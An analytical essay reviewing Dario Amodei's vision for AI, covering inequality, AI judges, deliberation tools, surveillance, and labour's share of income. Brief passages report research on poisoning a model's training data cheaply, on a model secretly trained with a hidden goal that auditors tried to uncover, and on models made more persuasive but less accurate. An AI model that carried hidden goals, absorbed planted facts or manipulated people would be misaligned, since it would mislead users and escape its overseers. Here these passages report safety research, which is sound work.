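People in richer countries already use AI more. Microsoft estimated that about 25% of working-age people in the richer global North used it in the second half of 2025, compared with 14% in the global South. Anthropic found in 2025 that countries with 1% higher income per person used Claude about 0.7% more per person. If that pattern held at all income levels, people in a country with an income of $75,000 per person would use Claude about 13 times as much as people in a country with $2,000 per person.

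Amodei expects falling prices to solve much of this problem, as they did for mobile phones, which spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa without charity. That comparison is fair for a chatbot but poor for a cancer treatment that requires a hospital, or for a vaccine that must stay cold where electricity is unreliable. Amodei is more optimistic about inequality within rich countries, where he thinks markets work better and voters will demand access to treatments that greatly improve their lives.

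Some people may also refuse what AI offers, which Amodei calls the "opt-out problem". He worries that the people who make the worst decisions will reject the tools that would help them decide better, and so fall further and further behind. He does not think it right to force anyone, but hopes that improving people's scientific understanding, perhaps with AI's help, will make a difference. He also expects the problem to fade, because people tend to adopt health and consumer technology eventually, even if they complain about it. The technologies that are held back, such as nuclear power, usually depend on collective political decisions.

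The history of polio in Nigeria partly supports Amodei, because refusal of the vaccine did fade. In 2003 several northern states suspended vaccination after rumours that the vaccine caused infertility, and the virus spread to more than a dozen other countries. Vaccination resumed within about a year, and Nigeria had eliminated wild polio by 2020. But the delay was longer than Amodei's forecast period. The suspension was also largely a political decision, like Burkina Faso's over the mosquitoes, so his distinction is less reassuring about public health than about phones.

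The trials in Kenya and Sierra Leone suggest that the gap could also widen among people who don't opt out of AI. The struggling entrepreneurs accepted its help and did worse, while weaker students gained much less than classmates who used the same tutor.

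## Whether AI can strengthen democracy, courts and individual rights

Governments largely determine whether new treatments and wealth reach the people who need them. But Amodei doesn't expect AI to favour democracy or peace by itself, because both sides of a conflict can use it. If anything, he expects it to help autocrats, who rely on propaganda and surveillance. He also recalls the failed hopes that trade would make China more liberal and that the internet would weaken dictators.

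Amodei's optimism depends on a coalition of democracies gaining a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from its rivals. The coalition would then use its superior weapons to deter autocracies and offer AI's benefits to countries that support it.

Given that lead, Amodei thinks AI could make courts more impartial, protect rights, help citizens agree, deliver public services and strengthen dissidents. He calls these ideas "somewhat vague" and possibly "unrealistically utopian", but researchers have tested several of them.

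### Consistent judgments in court

Laws often contain vague standards, such as the American ban on "cruel and unusual punishment", and the people who interpret them can be biased. Ordinary software is too rigid to apply such standards. Amodei argues that AI is the first technology that can make "broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable and mechanical way". He thinks AI could at least help judges decide, though he doesn't propose replacing them.

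Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The case was a war-crimes appeal by a general who had supplied an army that attacked civilians. The main legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that required this proof, which favoured overturning his conviction, and the others received one that did not. The experimenters also varied the general's character, which had no legal relevance. In one version he regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, and in the other he mocked the court.

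The human judges tended to favour the sympathetic general and gave the precedent little weight. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the general's character, as law students had done in another experiment. Other AI models mostly did the same. Only about eight judges saw each of the four versions, so the size of the human bias is uncertain.

University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a second experiment, in which human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made errors, while the models were completely consistent and made none. Posner still doubts that AI would be the better judge, and asked in an April 2026 lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Experienced judges may bend a rule when applying it strictly would be unjust, although that discretion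 also allows their prejudices to affect decisions.

Both experiments supplied fairly clear rules, whereas Amodei's argument is about vague ones. Models have been less reliable on harder questions. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme wrote 500 questions based on real cases and asked models which side should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes gave different answers to the same question, even at their most predictable settings. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models' answers could also change when researchers reworded a question about the ordinary meaning of a legal term without changing its content.

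A court could fix the first problem by asking the model many times and taking the majority answer. If a model favours one side 55% of the time, the majority of 1,001 answers will favour that side more than 99.9% of the time. Voting would not fix the sensitivity to wording, which lawyers would quickly learn to exploit, or remove any bias that the answers share. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes a study of simulated jurors in sexual assault cases. The models varied less than people and were slower to convict, but showed the same psychological biases.

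Even a perfectly consistent system can't satisfy every reasonable idea of fairness. Some American courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Suppose that, in each of two groups, a tool labels 70% of future reoffenders high-risk, and 70% of the people it labels high-risk do reoffend. The tool is equally accurate for both groups by these two measures, but if one group has a higher reoffending rate, a larger share of its non-reoffenders will be wrongly labeled high-risk.

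| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People labelled high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Correct high-risk labels | 350 | 140 |
| Wrong high-risk labels | 150 | 60 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled | 30% | 7.5% |

A person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be labeled wrongly as a similar person in group B. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that an imperfect tool cannot equalize all these rates if the groups reoffend at different rates. Someone still has to choose which kind of equality matters most, even if the AI is more intelligent.

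### How courts already use AI

Surveys suggest that most US federal judges use AI tools in some way, according to the University of Chicago Law School. One appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the answer didn't decide the case. The American Arbitration Association, which settles disputes privately, has built an AI system intended to make decisions faster and much cheaper. Lawyers keep filing documents that cite cases AI invented.

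Some judges and scholars hope that a model's answers can serve as objective evidence of what words mean to ordinary people. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, call this a false promise. Outsiders may also be able to influence the answers. A speaker quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* cited Google research showing that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data for as little as $60 by buying expired web domains.

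The best evidence from working courts comes from Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built an assistant called JudgeGPT that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first got the assistant and training in using it, the second got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course.

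Districts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases. A district with a typical share of them resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and the researchers found little sign of worse writing or new gender or religious bias. They estimate that the courts saved at least $10 for every dollar spent on the assistant.

A 6.3% increase is valuable in a country with 2.26 million pending cases, but it is stronger evidence that justice became faster than that it became fairer. The number of appeals is a weak measure of fairness, since people who can't afford a lawyer may accept a bad decision. The training also mattered, because it quadrupled use of the assistant and moved judges towards tasks such as improving a text and away from open-ended legal questions whose answers are harder to check.

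### Inspecting AI for bias and monitoring the police

Posner's first objection to AI judges is that a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its decision. Amodei hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will solve this and reveal hidden biases "in a way that is simply not possible with humans".

Researchers have already reduced racial and sex bias in AI decisions in a simple setting. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks asked models to choose job applicants for interview. When they added realistic details about the employer, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with interview rates differing by up to 12% between otherwise identical applicants. The models' written reasoning didn't mention race or sex. Karvonen and Marks then found the internal signals that represented these traits and neutralized them, which reduced the gap to below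 2.5% in every test.

They knew which bias to look for, though, and finding an unknown one is harder. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers secretly trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using the model's internal workings, its training data or both. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. A defendant's lawyer would probably be in the fourth team's position, because AI companies rarely let outsiders examine their best models. Anthropic also reported that year that its method for tracing a model's reasoning gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, so it might not explain the particular decision a court needs to understand.

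Amodei also suggests using AI to watch for rights violations by courts and police. In 2017 Stanford researchers used an earlier kind of language software to analyse recordings of 981 traffic stops in Oakland, California. They found that officers spoke less respectfully to Black drivers than to white ones, even after allowing for the seriousness of the offence and the outcome of the stop. No supervisor could review every recording from a large police force, so AI could reveal patterns that people would miss.

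But police forces usually decide whether to use such tools. Seattle's police department dropped an AI system for reviewing body-camera footage after the officers' union objected. A government could also use the software on recordings of the public. Constitutions would become "more self-enforcing", as Amodei hopes, only if an independent body had access to the recordings and the power to act on them.

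### Finding common ground

Schneier's *How AI Will Change Democracy* describes democracy as a way of turning individual preferences into group decisions. AI could help by summarizing what thousands of people want and suggesting statements they might all accept.

Tessler et al. (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in four steps:

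1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question.
2. One AI model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a statement.
4. The members criticize that statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write a better one.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and rated the AI's statements clearer and less biased. Groups that used the AI were less divided afterwards, but groups that only read one another's opinions were not. The AI's advantage was modest, however, and the human mediators were ordinary participants paid a bonus for writing well, not professionals.

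*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, accepts the results but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic discussion. People who only exchange text with a machine may agree on a paragraph without coming to trust one another. Whoever runs the machine also chooses the question and could bias the drafts. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that relatively little empirical work has examined how well such systems perform.

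Anthropic tried a related method on its own product in 2023, with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for an AI and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, software that identifies statements with support across different groups. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's principles performed about as well as one trained on the company's and showed less social bias. Anthropic decided which of the public's ideas to adopt, and in 2024 it added a principle about disability to the rules for Claude.

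A larger exercise followed in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025. Nearly 8,000 residents, about a tenth of the city, submitted about 4,000 ideas for its future and cast more than a million votes, and AI helped summarize the results. More than half of the ideas had the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them. That is encouraging in a polarized country, but the participants were volunteers, and people agree more easily that a city needs more restaurants than on who should pay for its roads.

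### Claiming public services

Amodei imagines an AI whose job is to help people follow confusing rules and get everything the government legally owes them. About one in five Americans who qualify for the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers, don't claim it.

Early results from government chatbots have been discouraging. In March 2024 the news site The Markup found that New York City's chatbot was telling businesses to break the law. It said, for example, that employers could take a share of their workers' tips. The city kept the chatbot running, and in January 2026 a new mayor said he planned to end it. Britain was more cautious with a chatbot for its main government website. In the first trial, nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, but officials judged them too inaccurate for a general release. In January 2026 the British government chose Anthropic to help build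 an assistant that would begin with advice for jobseekers.

Better models should make fewer such mistakes. A government's aims are a more lasting problem, because it can use a system that finds unclaimed benefits to look for reasons to take benefits away. Between 2015 and 2019 Australia used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to look for overpaid welfare. It spread people's yearly income evenly over the year, so someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight throughout. The government then demanded that hundreds of thousands of people repay false or inflated debts.

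Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and a thoughtful AI would have detected the error. But officials continued the scheme despite legal warnings. Amodei's proposal would therefore be safer if the AI worked for the citizen rather than the department that pays the benefit.

### Dissidents, censorship and persuasion

Amodei thinks AI could weaken dictatorships, partly because healthier, happier and better-educated people tend to be less drawn to authoritarian leaders. He also thinks free information undermines such leaders if they can't block it. Repressive governments survive partly by keeping people who oppose them unsure how many others do too. Srđa Popović, who helped to overthrow Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, has written about ways to overcome that uncertainty. Amodei imagines everyone having access to a superhuman AI version of Popović.

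However, a private adviser can't easily create common knowledge. People need to see one another protest, or at least know that others have received the same message. An AI could help them plan a protest, but anyone who discussed it with the AI would also create evidence for the police.

The largest obstacle is access. In *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, Corr (2025) welcomes the plan and suggests that autocracies might voluntarily lift censorship in return for AI's benefits. That seems optimistic, since a ruler who expected free information to end the regime would have strong reason to refuse. At present, most Chinese people can't legally use American chatbots. China blocks many foreign services, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there.

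Chinese AI models reproduce the country's political censorship. In a 2026 study, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36% of them and Baidu's refused 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused less than 3%. If a company publishes a model's internal settings, other people can sometimes remove the censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer such questions. A technically skilled dissident could run a similar model privately, but most people will use whatever app is legal and convenient.

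Studies of persuasion support Amodei's concession more than his hopes. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues found that people who talked to an AI about a conspiracy theory they held believed it about 20% less afterward, and that the effect lasted at least two months. But when Costello and others told a model to argue for conspiracy theories in a 2026 experiment, it raised belief about as much as a model arguing against them lowered it.

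Talking to an AI can also change people's political opinions. Before the 2024 US election, researchers had people chat with an AI that supported one of the candidates. The version that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a political advertisement. A British study of nearly 77,000 people, published in 2025, found that extra training could make models up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

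Researchers paid people in these experiments to read an AI's arguments, so the effects would probably be smaller in ordinary life, where people can ignore them. The experiments also involved open debate in democracies, whereas a government that controlled the only available chatbot could repeat its message for years without a reply.

### Who would control the tools

Most of Amodei's proposals require AI to have a great deal of information about people and to influence what they believe or receive, so whoever controls the AI could also use it to hold power. Amodei takes this more seriously in *The Adolescence of Technology* than in the 2024 essay. He points out that dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, and that autonomous weapons would remove this obstacle. AI could also read a country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government,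 or influence each citizen through an AI companion that had gathered information about them for years.

Amodei is most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies that lead in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own. He thinks democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He asks for great caution and oversight with autonomous weapons because he fears leaving too few "fingers on the button".

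Existing law may not protect people from AI surveillance. Amodei thinks the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution. Until now, nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and estimate each person's loyalty. He would support a new law or even a constitutional amendment to prevent this. But in a later essay he compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If he is right about their speed, the government could have these surveillance tools before the new legal protections are in place.

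The Decoder notes that critics of the *Adolescence* essay pointed to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, whose software helps US immigration authorities track migrants. Weeks later, in February 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The refusal shows that a company can keep to its limits despite serious consequences. But OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within days, so one company's refusal is a weak protection. It is also uncomfortable for a private company to decide what an elected government may do.

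Democracy might weaken even if nobody misused AI. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who used to lead a team at Anthropic, said in an interview that countries became democratic largely because they competed with one another, and those that educated their people and gave them political power had stronger economies and armies. He argued that if AI does the work and the fighting, governments will have less reason to keep citizens content. *Is Democracy a Fad?* makes a similar argument and adds that nearly all states were dictatorships until the past two centuries, and that ancient Greek democracy lasted only a couple of centuries.

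Amodei agrees that democracy depends partly on the economy's need for ordinary people, and worries that extreme wealth will let a few people control policy. At its height, John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of the American economy, a share that would be worth about $600 billion today. Elon Musk had roughly $700 billion by January 2026. Amodei recommends higher taxes, philanthropy and close scrutiny of AI companies.

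This argument is strongest against Amodei's claim that health and wealth promote democracy. They may have done so partly because healthy, educated people were useful to the state. But citizens of existing democracies can still vote, and they could use their votes to keep their political power while governments still need them.

### The dispute of November 2026

A public argument about handing decisions to AI began on November 25, shortly after Anthropic went public. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Litigation had revealed an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman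 had said earlier that month that he wanted people to have "agency over the future", though neither named Anthropic.

Mills also collected Amodei's past remarks. In February he had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but that in many other cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine it.

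Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposed letting AI govern but was more open to letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software on its own (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will' to AI*). Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*).

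Those remarks are mostly compatible with his reply, because trusting AI with a dangerous task is different from letting it rule. But the distinction is least clear in the public institutions he hopes to improve. Deciding whether someone goes to prison or qualifies for a benefit is both a task and part of governing. A judge with thousands of cases could stay formally in charge while signing whatever the AI drafted. The training in Pakistan discouraged judges from having JudgeGPT write whole texts, which left more of the decision with them.

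## Work, income and meaning when AI does most tasks

Even if people keep control of their governments, they could find that nobody needs their work. Amodei asks separately how people would earn a living and what would give their lives meaning. He is fairly relaxed about meaning and finds the economic question harder.

### Comparative advantage and the last tenth of a job

In 2024 Amodei expected comparative advantage to protect workers for a while. This is the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in the work it gives up least to do.

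Suppose that in an hour an AI system can either draft 100 contracts or direct a robot that repairs two taps, while a person can draft one contract or repair one tap. The AI is better at both, but in the time it takes to repair a tap it could draft 50 contracts, while the person could draft only one. The AI's owner therefore does best by having it draft contracts and paying a plumber to repair taps, as long as the plumber charges less per tap than 50 contracts are worth. Amodei expects people to keep this kind of advantage longest in physical work.

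He makes a related argument about jobs that AI can only partly do. If AI does a share s of a job at no cost, and the worker spends the whole day on the rest, then

output per worker = previous output ÷ (1 − s).

When AI does 90% of a job, each worker produces ten times as much. Amodei expects pay to rise and new jobs to form around what AI does well, so that the remaining 10% expands "to continue to employ almost everyone".

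If AI does 90% of a job, the same number of people keep that job only if customers want ten times as much of what it produces. They might want ten times as much software, but a company needs only one payroll, however cheap payroll accounting becomes. If demand only triples, employers need 30 of every 100 workers. As AI improves, the required growth in demand increases. If AI did 99% of the job, demand would have to grow a hundredfold, and if it did 100%, no work would be left for people however much demand grew.

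Amodei's example is farming, where demand for food did not keep up with productivity. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and only a few percent do now. Former farm workers found jobs in factories and later in offices, so his argument depends on new kinds of work that AI can't do.

In the long run, Amodei expects AI to become so capable and cheap that comparative advantage no longer helps people. If the AI in the example learned to repair 100 taps an hour, its owner would pay a plumber no more than the value of one contract. People could still sell their labor, but they might not earn enough to live on. He adds in his 2026 essay that if AI is thousands of times more productive, even tiny costs of arranging a trade could make hiring a person pointless.

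Noah Smith is more hopeful in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but still thinks most people could have well-paid jobs, many of them much like those of 2024. Because computing power is limited, he argues, its owners will save it for the most valuable uses and leave other tasks to people. A reader of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the main objection to this kind of argument, which is that keeping a person alive takes physical resources, and if AI can turn the same resources into more work, it makes economic sense to give them to the AI. Smith's conclusion therefore depends on computing staying scarce without food, land and energy becoming too expensive for workers.

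*What will remain for people to do* gives two more reasons why some paid work might survive. Customers may prefer a person for certain services, and some decisions may seem to require a human's moral judgment. Amodei doubts that such work would employ nearly everyone. He writes that many people already find it easier to tell their problems to an AI than to a therapist. His sister thought Claude had a better bedside manner than the staff treating her during a difficult pregnancy.

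### How Amodei's tone changed

In his 2024 essay, Amodei expected mostly good news in the short run and trouble in the long run. Seven months later, he was warning about the short run. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported his view that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He said AI companies and governments should stop "sugar-coating" this. According to Fortune (2025), he felt the people building the technology had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming".

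By January 2026 he was willing to "bet pretty strongly" against AI following the path of farm machinery, and gave four reasons:

- **Speed.** In about two years, AI went from struggling with a line of code to writing nearly all the code of some engineers. Workers can't retrain that quickly.
- **Breadth.** A graduate who can't find work in finance can usually try consulting or law, which call for similar abilities. AI may disrupt all three at once, and it will also be good at many of the new jobs that would normally replace them.
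- **Ability.** AI has improved from the level of a weak programmer to that of a very strong one. If it does the same in other work, it will displace less able people first, and they can't easily retrain. Amodei fears an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass".
- **Gaps.** Workers have usually survived automation by doing what the machine couldn't. AI companies look for such gaps after each release and train the next model to fill them.

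The last reason undermines the 90/10 argument because it implies that AI will soon be able to do the remaining 10% too. The evidence for it is good in programming, where success is easy to check and companies can generate large numbers of practice tasks. It is weaker for jobs in which nobody can quickly tell whether the work was done well.

His wording has also become milder. Axios wrote that AI could "wipe out" the jobs. In the January essay, Amodei wrote that it could "displace" them and, elsewhere, that it would "disrupt" them, which may not eliminate them. He also agreed that AI was probably not displacing workers yet.

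In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. Fortune (2026) described this as in "sharp tension" with Amodei's warnings. The two differ mostly in tone, because McCrory was describing the present and Amodei's original forecast runs until May 2030.

### Wages that rise and then fall

In Kording and Marinescu's economic model, where physical work and intelligence depend on each other, automation affects wages in two opposite ways. In a restaurant, for example, AI at first improves marketing and purchasing, so each cook serves more customers and is worth more to the owner. Then people who used to do office work apply for kitchen jobs. Because the number of stoves is limited, each extra cook adds less, and wages fall.

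In the economists' main simulation, the first effect is stronger early on, but the second is stronger once AI does most office tasks. Early pay rises would therefore be poor evidence that workers are safe. *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* says this pattern "isn't a prediction", because it depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

In Kording and Marinescu's model, wages depend partly on how fast the supply of AI grows. If it doubles every six months while automation proceeds, wages rise throughout and then level off, because more AI makes the remaining physical work more valuable, and this outweighs the effect of displaced workers crowding into that work. Wages also depend on how readily customers accept virtual substitutes for physical services, such as a video lesson instead of a teacher in the room. The more readily they do, the more output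 grows and the further wages fall late in the process. Kording and Marinescu suggest slowing automation, investing in buildings and equipment for displaced workers to use, and perhaps taxing virtual substitutes for in-person services.

In their model, automation can't lower wages unless the share of workers in jobs that can be done remotely is falling, and people can check whether it is.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers a more extreme case, in which computers can do every kind of work, including physical work with the help of machines. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. To keep growing, an economy needs more bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, but not more supplementary work, which might include the arts, hospitality and academic economics.

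As computing power grows, AI takes over all the bottleneck work. In the simplest version, output then depends on a sum:

output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to replace all human work).

An hour of someone's work is worth exactly the computing it saves, so a wage can't rise above the cost of that computing. The same limit applies to supplementary work, since employers would automate it if people charged more. Total output keeps growing with the supply of computers while wages stay under this limit, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

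Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of how far away this is. He cites estimates that a brain performs at least 10¹⁶ operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. At that rate, eight billion brains would perform 8 × 10²⁵, or 80,000 times as many as the computers. Computing power grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and the early 2020s, and at that pace computers would match the brains in 25 to 30 years. But AI may need far less computing than a brain to do someone's job, in which case the change would come sooner and the ceiling on wages would be lower.

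The model's most surprising result is that workers as a group earn more than they did before AI. The proof is that some of them could move to a zone without AI, produce what they used to, and earn their old wages. If the economy is organised efficiently, they must therefore earn at least as much outside the zone. The argument fails if AI companies bid up the price of land or energy that the zone would need, although Restrepo expects AI to make these more plentiful. The result also covers only workers' total earnings, so individual workers can lose badly, above all if new AI abilities arrive suddenly and there is plenty of computing power to run them. A person whose skill was the last bottleneck in a field might earn a great deal until AI learned it, and then lose most of that pay at once.

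*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one assumption, so that machines can never do one essential physical task, and finds that people would instead keep a fixed share of all income. It uses a geometric average of cognitive and physical work, in which labour's share equals the weight on physical work. With a weight of 0.3, people would keep 30% of income however much computing power there was, and their wages would grow as fast as the economy. Workers' prospects therefore depend heavily on how capable robots become. Amodei expects AI to speed up robotics, and thinks physical jobs will protect workers only for a short time.

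### Young workers and labour's share of income

The clearest early sign of trouble is among workers in their early twenties. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues published a study of records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. The drop was concentrated in jobs where people mainly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

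AI may not explain all of this. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. The Stanford team compared workers within the same company, which partly controls for these factors. But the fall began when chatbots could do very little of a programmer's job, which is evidence against AI having caused it from the start.

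Broader studies from 2025 found almost no effect of AI on work or pay. Researchers at Yale and Brookings concluded that the mix of American jobs had not changed unusually fast in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and could rule out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 1%. In March 2026, Anthropic's economists found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers exposed to AI, but they found that young people were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, though this result was barely statistically significant.

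These results are compatible. An employer that stops hiring graduates doesn't add to unemployment among its existing staff, and a graduate who takes a different job or goes back to university doesn't count as unemployed. If AI is the cause, the damage has begun where Amodei said it would, in entry-level office work, but a fall of 13 or 14% is still far from half.

The other statistic people cite is labour's share of income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits are on course to make up less than half of American income over a whole year, for the first time in records going back to 1929. The Bureau of Labor Statistics instead measures labour's share of the output of non-farm businesses, which was 53.0% in the same quarter, the lowest since 1947.

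Falling towards zero is what Restrepo's model predicts, but there are several other explanations for the decline:

- It began long before modern AI. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) cites a speech by Barr of the Federal Reserve, who said that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and started to fall in 2001.
- Workers have lost bargaining power in the past five years, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*.
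- Some of the fall is an effect of the tax system. Doctors, consultants and others who own their firms can save tax by calling their earnings profit. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* cites an estimate that this accounts for about a third of the decline.
- Prices and productivity have grown faster than wages. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports the economist Gregory Daco's view that the recent productivity gains predate AI.

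The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) found that the latest fall in labor's share of income followed a similar pattern to earlier ones. One of its economists told S&P Global (2026) that the share seemed to be falling in every industry. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the fall should be steepest where companies use AI most. Haver Analytics adjusted the figures for certain taxes and concluded that, as of early 2026, the dramatic AI-driven decline many people expect "hasn't happened yet".

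Even if AI reduced labour's share of income, workers would not necessarily become poorer. Average pay is labour's share multiplied by output per worker. If the share fell from 60% to 50% while output per worker rose by 30%, pay would rise by about 8%. Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate in *Resolving the automation paradox* that the falling share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, because automation raised output by more than it reduced labour's share. But they studied an economy that still needed human workers, so their result is not evidence that wages would rise if AI removed that need.

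### Income without work

Amodei offers some suggestions for that case but no plan. The simplest is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which he thinks would be only a small part of the answer. The strangest is an economy run by AI systems, which would distribute resources according to what they judged worth rewarding in people, with that judgment ultimately derived from human values. He also mentions Whuffie, a reputation-based currency from a science-fiction novel by Cory Doctorow. He concedes that all these ideas have "tons of possible problems" and that some could lead to exploitation.

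In 2026 Amodei made more practical proposals. Besides higher taxes, he proposed that governments collect better data on job losses, that AI companies encourage customers to do more with the same staff instead of cutting jobs, and that rich companies keep paying employees who no longer produce anything of economic value. He regards these as ways to gain time. Restrepo adds the option of treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the income from it.

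If growth is anything like Amodei's forecast, there could be enough money to support everyone. Ten years of 10% growth would raise American income per person from $75,000 to roughly $195,000, and a fifth of that, shared equally, would give each person $39,000 a year. A government would have to collect the money from whoever owned the computers, which is a political problem. It would be harder to solve if ordinary people had lost the bargaining power that comes from being needed as workers.

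Basic income trials have been reassuring about people's behaviour, but they can't show how people would live if AI did most tasks. In an American trial that reported in 2024, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than a comparison group who received $50 a month. Their stress fell in the first year, but the improvement did not last. The payments were temporary and too small to live on, so nearly everyone still needed a job.

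### Whether a life without useful work can have meaning

Amodei thinks a task probably doesn't become meaningless just because AI could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to trouble them. He might spend a day trying to get faster at cycling up a mountain, though plenty of people are quicker. He believes that meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people could still spend years on a very difficult project, as they now do when they take up research or found a company. Chess supports his view, since millions of people still play even though computers have been beating world champions since 1997.

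The comparison with research is weaker. A scientist looking for a cancer drug usually cares about the patients as well as the puzzle. Once AI has found the drug, someone could repeat the search for enjoyment, but this would not help any patients. Restrepo ends his paper on this point, arguing that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today, but that in the world he models "we would not be missed".

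In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of paid work because he thinks it makes many people's lives worse. But he worries that machines will cut the link between human effort and important results, such as curing diseases or discovering truths, and so leave less room for achievement. His preferred answer, which is close to Amodei's, is for people to devote themselves to games, including any challenge they set themselves, where skill and effort still decide the outcome.

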